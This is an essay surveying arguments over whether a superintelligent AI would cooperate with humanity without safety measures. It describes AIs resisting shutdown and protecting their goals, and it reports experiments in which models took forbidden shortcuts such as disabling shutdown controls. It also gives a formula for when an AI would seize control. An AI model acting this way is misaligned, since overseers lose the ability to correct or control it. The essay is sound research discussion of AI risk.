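# Would a Superintelligent AI Cooperate with Humanity Without Special Safety Measures?

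## Why a superintelligence might not care about people, and what could make it cooperate anyway

Whether a superintelligent AI would cooperate with humanity without special safety measures is an open question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including scientific research and dealing with other people. Some writers expect such an AI to treat people well even without such measures. They variously rely on its moral insight, the benefits of cooperation, the human culture it would have learned from, how little it would lose by leaving people alone, trade and law, competition between AI companies, or humans who had enhanced themselves enough to deal with it. Others answer that an AI could gain great power over people without caring about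 them.

A superintelligence could cooperate with people without valuing their welfare for its own sake. Cooperation means acting for mutual benefit and keeping agreements, whatever the motive, so a shopkeeper who gives honest change only because cheats lose customers is cooperating. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and wants only to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity and computing power. They will do this if it costs them less than putting up with the theft. The AI foresees their choice, so it pays the market price if they would punish it and steals if punishment would cost them more than the theft.

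The benevolence gap is the possible shortfall in an AI's concern for people relative to its power over them. In Thompson's example, the AI never cares about people, and the outcome depends on whether they can still retaliate without losing too much.

### What counts as doing nothing special

A special safety measure is anything someone does because an AI may be dangerous. Examples include human oversight of an AI's decisions, laws written to address the danger, and alignment training, which aims to make an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. Ordinary product development and general law, such as the law of contract or theft, do not count.

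Whether a measure counts as a special safety measure depends on the reason for it, and in practice reasons mix. A company that sells a chatbot trains it to be helpful and polite because rude chatbots do not sell, and would do so even if nobody had ever worried about AI. Much the same training also teaches the model to refuse requests for help with poisons, because the company fears both the harm and the bad publicity.

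This makes the good behaviour of present models hard to use as evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand people too well to do something monstrous because a goal was badly worded. He may be right, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o for both commercial and safety reasons, and we can't tell from its answer which of the two led it to refuse. An AI's description of what it would do is also weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

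What would justify taking no special safety action? The AI researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, treat "do nothing" as one proposal among many. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Ignoring the risk completely, they conclude, takes a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

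- AGI is very remote.
- There is no major risk from AGI even if someone creates it.
- Very little effective work is possible at this stage.
- It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reject all four. In response to the claim that AGI is remote, they argue that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident either way. They also compare AGI with asteroids. They use estimates that put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next hundred years below 0.1%, yet people still think the subject is worth studying. The claim that AGI is remote has since become harder to defend. Thompson cites a 2024 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047.

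Optimists who expect moral insight or trade to keep a superintelligence peaceful may conclude that AGI carries no major risk. They can agree that superintelligence may come soon, that safety research is possible and that human extinction would be terrible, and still see no need to act.

### The worry in three premises

The case against that belief needs one more distinction. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal, as most people want money. The worry then runs:

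1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence).
3. A superintelligence would have far more power than people, perhaps so much that they could not stop it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and having that skill does not determine which ends a mind pursues. A brilliant planner could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent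 mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely a particular company's AI is to have a goal like counting sand. Some philosophers reject it because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral truths and act on them.

The standard illustration of instrumental convergence is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the year before, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Even without malice or a love of life, the robot has a reason to resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess; to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play; and to protect its goals from being rewritten, because its future self might then not bother with chess.

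Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls such tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading, since people file tax returns for sound instrumental reasons and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He accepts the underlying idea, though, and adds that a modest goal offers little protection. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count. Each check has almost no value to the AI, but it has no reason to stop if it has no other use for the resources.

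Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI could gain power over people without being superintelligent. Software is easy to copy, so a population of AIs can grow fast. An AI that thinks twice as fast as a person would, other things being equal, win any timed intellectual contest. People may also hand over power gradually, relying on AIs for one decision after another until replacing them is no longer practical. AIs with that much power would be dangerous even if they were only indifferent to people, just as people who clear a forest to build houses harm the animals in it without bearing them a grudge.

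Because intelligence does not make an AI benevolent, a superintelligence might not care about people. It would then often have a reason to take things they need, and they might be unable to stop it. An AI that is not benevolent will cooperate only as long as circumstances give it a reason to. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which promotes human welfare because that happens to be the best way to get more digits. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it will turn on people at once, even though its goals have not changed.

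A superintelligence would not necessarily be hostile. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His logic is sound, but the example is less reassuring because an AI might lack those values.

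In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) formally examines whether seeking power would be rational more than half the time for an agent whose final goals were drawn at random. He finds some truth in the idea, but its predictions are limited because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without already knowing its goals. A choice between great wealth and high office would be an example. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore most predictive in the situation that the premise about power describes.

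Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds further gaps in the argument for AI risk. An AI might pursue a goal the way a person tries to make Walmart profitable, using forecasts and strategic plans without trying to maximise profit by every possible means. Its goals might also be short-term, like those of a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game and so has no reason to go off and accumulate resources for better chess. How far companies will build AIs with long-term goals depends partly on commercial incentives, and some of the jobs they want done, such as running a firm for years, do call for such goals.

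Experiments have not closed these gaps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use. The studies covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the review does not refute the theoretical argument, because that argument is about systems more capable than any yet tested.

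### Three routes from intelligence to good conduct

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, distinguish three ways intelligence might tend to produce good behaviour even if it doesn't guarantee benevolence: the AI could have direct instrumental reasons to behave well, have lasting benevolent dispositions, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each of these either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its makers deliberately design for it.

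An agent with direct instrumental reasons to behave well does so because it serves the agent's own goals. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox attributed such behaviour to other agents' power to monitor, punish and reward, which people may not have over a superintelligence. *Benevolence*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Fox edited, limits this kind of cooperation to agents of roughly equal power. That limit looks too strict, because in Thompson's model a much stronger AI still holds back unless all three of these conditions hold: people cannot punish it, they cannot leave for a rival AI, and it does not care about the future. Thompson assumes, however, that people keep producing something the AI wants.

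An agent that reliably keeps its word, even when breaking it would benefit it, can earn more trust than one that calculates each case afresh, and so receive offers that a pure opportunist would not. Humans develop such a character slowly and can fake it. Bostrom suggests that an AI might adopt one directly, by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting others verify the change. This would be an exception to the rule that agents protect their existing goals. It works only if people can read the AI's goals well enough to check them, and if the AI needs their trust enough to give up some freedom of action.

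The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence comes to care about people for their own sake. Humans sometimes do this after first treating others well for personal advantage, an idea that the LessWrong entry traces to Immanuel Kant. The entry considers this shift unlikely in a powerful AI because, as with the chess robot, an agent that replaces its current goals makes them less likely to be achieved. This objection is strongest for an AI that already has settled goals and control over them, and weaker for one that is still acquiring its goals while people train it.

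### A rule for comparing the mechanisms

The mechanisms that optimists propose work on different parts of an AI's choice, and a single formula makes them easier to compare. The one below is a simplification devised here; none of the authors above proposes it. Suppose an AI can either go on cooperating or try to seize control. It cooperates when

B ≥ p(S − kH) + (1 − p)F

B is the value to the AI of continued cooperation, and p is its chance of seizing control if it tries. S is the value to the AI of succeeding, and F is the value of its situation after a failed attempt. H is the harm that success would do to people, and k is the weight the AI gives to that harm. The weight k is positive if the AI is somewhat benevolent, zero if it is indifferent, and negative if it is malevolent and would welcome the harm. The three premises do not imply that k is negative.

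With B = 60, S = 100 and F = 0, an attempt by an indifferent AI (kH = 0) is worth 100p, so seizing control is the better choice once p exceeds 0.6. If kH is 50, an attempt is worth 50p, which is below 60 even when success is certain, so seizing control is never the better choice. If kH is 20, the threshold rises only to 0.75, and kH has to reach 40 before seizing control is no better than cooperating when success is certain. If the AI is indifferent but failure would be much worse for it, with F at −100, the threshold is 0.8. Punishment cannot deter an AI that is certain to succeed, because F then drops out of the sum.

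The closest published parallel is a framework by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who illustrates it with an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She weighs how satisfied she is with her job, her 50% chance of getting away with it, how much she would value life on the run with 10 million dollars, her dislike of lying and stealing, and her fear of getting caught. With the numbers above and no scruples, she stays honest at a 50% chance of success, since half of 100 is less than 60. At a 70% chance, only scruples would stop her.

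Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether even a superintelligent agent's incentives would favour a bid for power by default. He observes that the classic argument that they would assumes an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would be unlikely to fail, and it could look for a path that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Its choice would then depend on whether it values control more than the best alternative.

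Experiments on current models have tested one term of the rule, B, on a small scale. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval or disabling the controls that would shut down a long computation. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the researchers lowered B by blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Because the companies behind such models already give them alignment training, the 5.1% rate can't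 be used to predict what an AI without that training would do.

The rule treats the choice as a single decision by an AI that weighs expected values consistently, which real systems may not do. It also measures harm by the AI's own values. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a machine built to satisfy human preferences that rewires people's brains so that their preferences become easy to satisfy. Such a machine would put H close to zero, so even a high k would not protect anyone.

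Each proposed mechanism is meant to change one or more of the terms:

| Proposed mechanism | Term it is meant to change |
|---|---|
| Moral insight | Raises k. This needs moral realism (some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants) and moral internalism (whoever judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it). |
| Rewards of cooperation | Raises B through future dealings and lowers F through retaliation. |
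| Human culture | Raises k, because the AI picks up concern for people from what they have written. |
| Low cost of sparing humanity | Brings B close to S, so that even a tiny k is enough. |
| Trade and law | Trade raises B through comparative advantage: people may give up least of other things to produce a good, even if the AI is better at producing everything. Law lowers p and F. |
| Competition between AI companies | Raises k, if customers choose AIs that care about them and drive out the rest. |
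| Enhanced humans | Lowers p, because people could resist, and raises B, because they would be more useful partners. |

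## The claim that greater intelligence brings moral insight

Some people expect a superintelligence to treat humans well because it would understand right and wrong better than humans do. The idea is much older than AI. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Immanuel Kant based morality on reason. If they were right about minds in general, a more intelligent AI would also behave better, and special safety measures would be unnecessary.

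For this to guarantee good treatment, five things must all be true:

1. Moral truths exist (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it to act on them (moral internalism).
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.
5. The truths favour treating humans well.

The guarantee fails if any of these five claims is false. An AI could be an excellent moral philosopher but have no interest in doing right, or it could be devoted to doing right and conclude that humans should be replaced by something better. Confidence in the whole argument should therefore be lower than confidence in any one claim. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that those before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. A 33% chance that morality alone would restrain an AI would be good news, but it is too low to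 justify leaving out safety measures when human survival may be at stake.

### Reasons to expect moral insight

According to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Kant held that a more rational being sees more clearly what is moral and has a stronger motive to do it. David Hume, by contrast, held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Kant is right, and if intelligence comes with the kind of rationality he meant, AIs would become more moral as they became more intelligent. But the second condition may not hold, because Kant may have built morality into his idea of reason. In that case, a mind could be superb at prediction and planning without being rational in his sense.

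An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes Kant's side more appealing. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. He has no false beliefs, yet his preference looks irrational. If a sufficiently intelligent mind would drop a preference like that, perhaps it would also drop the final goal of making paperclips. But the man's preferences are consistent, and if intelligence is only skill at planning, more of it would just make him better at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

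The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), makes a more modest case. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the "practical" version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's intelligence gives no reason to expect better goals. He thinks that when intelligence and goals are that disconnected, someone has usually worked to separate them. Since "orthogonal" means at right angles, he calls his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

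Aaronson's main evidence is education. He argues that anyone who accepts the practical version has to think education only makes people better at getting what they already want. He believes it has also improved what they want by widening their empathy, and that it helped end slavery and emancipate women. The philosopher Peter Singer called this widening of concern the expanding circle, and he also credited much of it to reasoning.

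Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of this claim. He thinks most of the academics who became Nazis were second-rate people who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies had Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann and Alan Turing, and in his view they won partly because the more moral side attracted the more intelligent people.

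The war is weaker evidence than he suggests. Many of the scientists on his list were Jewish and could not have worked for Nazi Germany whatever their intelligence, so their choice of side shows little about whether intelligence makes people moral. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union. The argument from education is better, but people who learn to extend their sympathy have some to begin with, and an AI might have none. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and suggested testing the claim.

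In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that past moral progress is a good guide to the future. People judge progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. The spread of liberal values may have depended on who industrialised first and who won the wars, or on economic conditions that advanced AI would end. Moral progress has also been uneven. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals in them. Farmed animals cannot protest or go on strike, as groups that suffered discrimination could. If progress happened because victims had some power to press their case, it is a poor precedent for people who have lost their power to an AI.

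Aaronson may disagree with Bostrom less than it appears, since Bostrom's thesis is only about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people easily take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", a much stronger claim than the standard arguments aim to establish. Aaronson attacks only the stronger claim. If he is right that intelligence and good goals tend to go together, an uncaring superintelligence is less likely but still possible.

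*Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, by the philosopher David Pearce, makes the bolder argument that a mind which understood everything would have to care about others. By full-spectrum superintelligence, Pearce means a mind that grasps what experiences feel like as well as it grasps logic and physics. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch themselves. Someone who felt everybody's pain as their own could not casually inflict it. Pearce thinks that sociopaths, who are usually said to know their victims suffer and not care, also lack knowledge, because they do not grasp the suffering from the inside. On this view, selfishness is a kind of ignorance that a perfect intelligence would not have.

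Pearce makes an exception for AIs without feelings, which could turn all the matter within reach into bliss or agony with no understanding of what they were doing. A comment under his essay adds that humans understand others partly by reusing the mental machinery they use to model themselves, and that an AI need not work this way. Another commenter replied that an unfeeling AI could take over the world but would still lack full-spectrum intelligence. This reply preserves Pearce's conclusion but makes it irrelevant to most of the worry about superintelligence, which is that it could outplan people whether or not it felt anyone's pain.

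### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers to warn about AI, once believed that a superintelligence would do what is right. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote on a mailing list that if something is the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligent beings to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain of this. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he did not see why that should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

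Yudkowsky took his earlier reasoning apart ten years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). In 1997 he had argued roughly as follows. Suppose life has no meaning. Then every outcome has a value of zero, whatever anyone does. If q is the probability of this, the expected value of an action is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × (its value if life has meaning)

so q cannot change which action comes out best, and people should act as if life has meaning. Humans have failed to discover what that meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity had to mean either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing is right or wrong and so there was no reason to refrain from building it.

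The arithmetic is sound, but the choice Yudkowsky offered his critics leaves out the possibility they were worried about, which is that wiping out humanity is wrong and the AI does it anyway. He overlooked this because he thought any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. Without noticing, he had assumed that whatever could compel every possible mind was also what people mean by "right".

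Yudkowsky gave up this belief when he arrived at the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the idea came to him while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He saw what this effect had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, which also steer the future. A physical effect does not consider whether its outcomes are good, and if intelligence is a process of the same general kind, a designer could point it at any outcome. Yudkowsky then realised that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have destroyed humanity for nothing, turning everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

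In a later summary of his views, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky states that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Caplan's reply is critical, but he agrees that AIs are not automatically nice.

Yudkowsky's new picture shows how an intelligent machine could be indifferent to morality, but not that the machines companies build will be. Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one.

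### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon develop a similar doubt into an objection to the whole case for AI risk. They accept that a superintelligence would be out of human control, and they accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they think the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a goal the system already has. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the two claims, the conclusion that AI poses a risk does not follow from them.

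Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier looking for good ways to carry out his orders. They compare general intelligence to the commander of the army, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program plays better than any human but never considers anything beyond the board. If it realised that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply, it would be reasoning about the world outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should stop there. They argue that people who warn about AI expect a vastly improved Go program to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon see no principled reason for allowing some of these thoughts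 and excluding others.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the case for AI risk requires only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since humans can, but doubts that this would change them. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge the two goals only by its present one, so, like Omohundro's chess robot, it will nearly always keep the goal it has. It would switch for the sake of the paperclips if, for example, a stronger AI captured it and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it switched, but threatened to smash it and every paperclip it could find if it refused.

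Häggström, discussing the Go program, distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to believe it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe that one. Whether it would believe that killing all humans is bad depends on what "bad" means. The statement is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go". If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program can see that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

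This is a good answer for an AI that already has one settled goal. It is less good for an AI with several vague goals, or one whose goals are still forming, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular. He assumes that a superintelligence can hold a fixed final goal in the first place, and that is part of what his opponents dispute. His answer would also fail if three philosophical views were true together:

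- moral realism
- moral cognitivism, by which he means here that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths
- a form of moral internalism strong enough to make any such agent act on them

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger somewhat. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

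Müller and Cannon are cautious too. They think that a powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage, and that the risk deserves study in case they are mistaken.

### Whether different minds would reach the same moral view

Philosophers disagree about even the first step of the argument, that moral truths exist. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it, 41% were in favour and 45% preferred externalism, which denies this. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung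 thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey can't establish which views are correct, but it shows that specialists don't generally agree on this combination.

If moral truths exist, a superintelligence might discover them by thinking hard, as it would mathematical ones. But a false belief in mathematics tends to lead to contradictions eventually, while a mistaken moral view may be consistent. If careful thinking only removes inconsistencies, minds that start from different values could end up with different but consistent views. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to gain moral insight must therefore believe that reflection also lets a mind see moral truths it could not see before. Many people feel that this has happened to them, but it is hard to say how anyone would check.

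Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether powerful people would come to agree on the correct moral view, and act on it, if superintelligent advisers helped them think. They suggest asking the same question about AIs and aliens. They think present agreement among humans is a poor guide to the answer. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree about them may still disagree about what to use them for. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge with more of it, just as two walkers who are close together ten metres from a shared starting point could be far apart after a hundred miles.

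If there are no moral truths, the Forethought essay finds little reason to expect agreement. Two people might both come to believe that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of a vast range of possible experiences are most valuable. If there are moral truths, shared beliefs become more likely, but the truth would probably strike most people as strange and even alien, so they would be less likely to want to follow it. And if moral beliefs motivate people, those who like their lives as they are have a reason not to acquire such beliefs, just as they may avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity.

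An AI that protects its goals would avoid moral inquiry if it expected the inquiry to change those goals, just as it would avoid having someone rewrite its code. But an AI that thought about ethics for another purpose, such as predicting what people will do, might not see the change coming.

Häggström also describes a middle possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As an AI revised its goals, they might settle at one of a limited number of end points. Morality would be one of them, and others might be terrible for people. The end point would depend on the AI's starting goals, so its makers would still have to choose those goals with care.

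### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung argues that even if a superintelligence learned the moral truths, this alone would not change its behaviour. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips might answer every moral question better than any human, but it would use its knowledge of ethics, like its knowledge of steel, only where it helped make paperclips.

An obvious objection is that humans sometimes rethink what they live for. Dung first replies that a human's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people do not reason themselves out of. The comparison is imperfect, because people on hunger strike override the drive to eat, though they still feel hungry. His second reply is that the goals of many AI systems come from a source unrelated to their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule that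 scores the system's behaviour, and training makes the system better at scoring highly. Some systems that learned video games this way found an exploit and went round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Becoming highly skilled at this pointless task did not lead them to stop.

Such systems understand very little of the world, though, and a superintelligence would understand a great deal. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that learning to respond to moral facts and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, whose lack of moral feeling seems to go with other weaknesses in thinking. If he is right, an AI that learned to deal well with the real world would normally acquire moral sensitivity too, and removing it would damage the rest of its intelligence. Dung replies that a shared origin for moral skill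 and other skills would still not determine the AI's goals. That would require showing that an AI cannot acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He regards it as an open question whether developers can train wide-ranging real-world ability regardless of which reward they use. The optimist's case is more open here than in the other arguments because it depends on how AIs learn, which experiments can investigate. Railton's argument is similar to the argument that an AI would absorb decent values from human text.

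Moral internalism connects moral judgement to motivation by definition. Dung thinks people misread it when they use it to argue that a superintelligence with moral insight would be motivated to act morally. He illustrates this with amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who always gives excellent advice about right and wrong but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person is possible, but they deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. On their view, when she calls an act "wrong", she means only something like "what other people call wrong". Strong internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the AI's judgement was not a sincere moral judgement, which would not make the AI any safer.

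So even if internalism is true, an intelligent AI may still lack moral motivation. An externalist can say that the AI knows killing is wrong and does not care, while an internalist has to say that an AI that does not care has not really judged killing to be wrong. The AI's intelligence and behavior are the same on both accounts.

Many internalists hold weaker views that offer still less protection. Some say that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may not be either. Others say that competing desires can defeat the motive, as when someone who believes they ought to give more to charity keeps the money. Bostrom similarly argues, against the Kantian argument, that even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI could have a desire strong enough to override them.

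An AI's moral motive can also be genuine but too weak to stop it from seizing control. In the earlier numerical example, an AI certain of success held back only if kH, its concern about the harm to people, was at least 40. If kH were 20, the AI would still seize control.

Many people do not separate moral knowledge from moral motivation when they think about AI. Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), report nine experiments with a total of 3,895 people. In one, 695 people in Britain read that experts had rated a man or an AI very high or very low in intelligence or in morality. Those who read about high intelligence also expected higher morality, for both the man and the AI. In another, participants read that a pill had made the man superhumanly intelligent, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for the AI. This raised their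 expectations of morality more for the AI than for the man.

The word "intelligence" might have suggested wisdom to these readers, so in later experiments Myers and Everett told participants to think only of the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. They asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and foreseeing harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. Participants expected both to be higher after the leap in intelligence. For motivation, the increase was about twice as large for the AI as for the man (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56). When asked directly what the leap would change, a group of 365 people expected the agent to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

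These experiments measure what people expect of imaginary agents, not whether intelligent machines really are more moral. They do suggest that people readily assume intelligence brings morality, even when a description gives no reason to, so the fact that the belief feels natural is weak evidence that it is true. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable current AI systems do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who expect a smarter AI to be more moral may therefore be right about today's products for the wrong reason, and may go on trusting AI if companies stop that training.

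### Whether morality would favour humans

Even if the rest of the argument is true and a superintelligence does whatever is morally right, people would be safe only if morality requires keeping them safe. Many moral views do require this. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that any agent who wants to be logically consistent must respect the basic rights of other agents, including humans. His argument would also support the claim that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally, because it relies only on consistency. But he assumes that every agent claims a right to what it needs in order to act. An AI could want electricity and take it without claiming a right to it.

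Other moral views are less favourable to humans. Pearce expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to be benevolent, but not to favour humans in particular, just as it would not favour one supposed race. He finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on existing in our present form. He thinks it would not wantonly hurt anyone, but might rebuild a person's matter and energy into a blissful and more intelligent being. Many people would regard that as killing the person, even if the intention were kind.

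Häggström recalls a similar case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain. A perfectly moral AI would then have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, meaning whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die.

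Müller and Cannon say that some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reject such views, discuss two writers who accept that machines might replace humanity. The philosopher Eric Dietrich points to the harm humans do to other species and to one another, and thinks our extinction would not matter if machines carried on what is good in us. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks that the fate of one planet's inhabitants is trivial on a cosmic scale, and that more intelligent machines would be better than we are. Dietrich's view gives no reason to neglect safety work, because someone would have to make sure the machines preserved what is good. De Garis's argument from scale would make the machines' fate trivial too, at least while they live on one planet.

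If an AI thought that replacing humans would be an improvement, H would be negative in the rule for comparing mechanisms, and caring more about doing right would make the AI more dangerous. In the same numerical example, a kH of −20 would make success worth 120 to the AI, and it would prefer to seize control if its chance of success were above 50%, instead of 60%.

Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Someone can accept that and still want to survive. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies in the accessible universe become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But humans could insist on this only if they could choose the AI's values when they built it. An AI bound to follow the moral truth would leave them the Milky Way only if morality allowed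 it.

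## The claim that cooperation pays for any intelligent agent

An AI with no interest in morality might still treat people well because it benefits from doing so. Agents who keep their agreements get help from others and avoid making enemies. A superintelligence would understand this at least as well as people do, so some writers expect it to cooperate with humanity out of self-interest. They can cite a well-known result in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

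### How repeated dealings make cooperation pay

The result concerns a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

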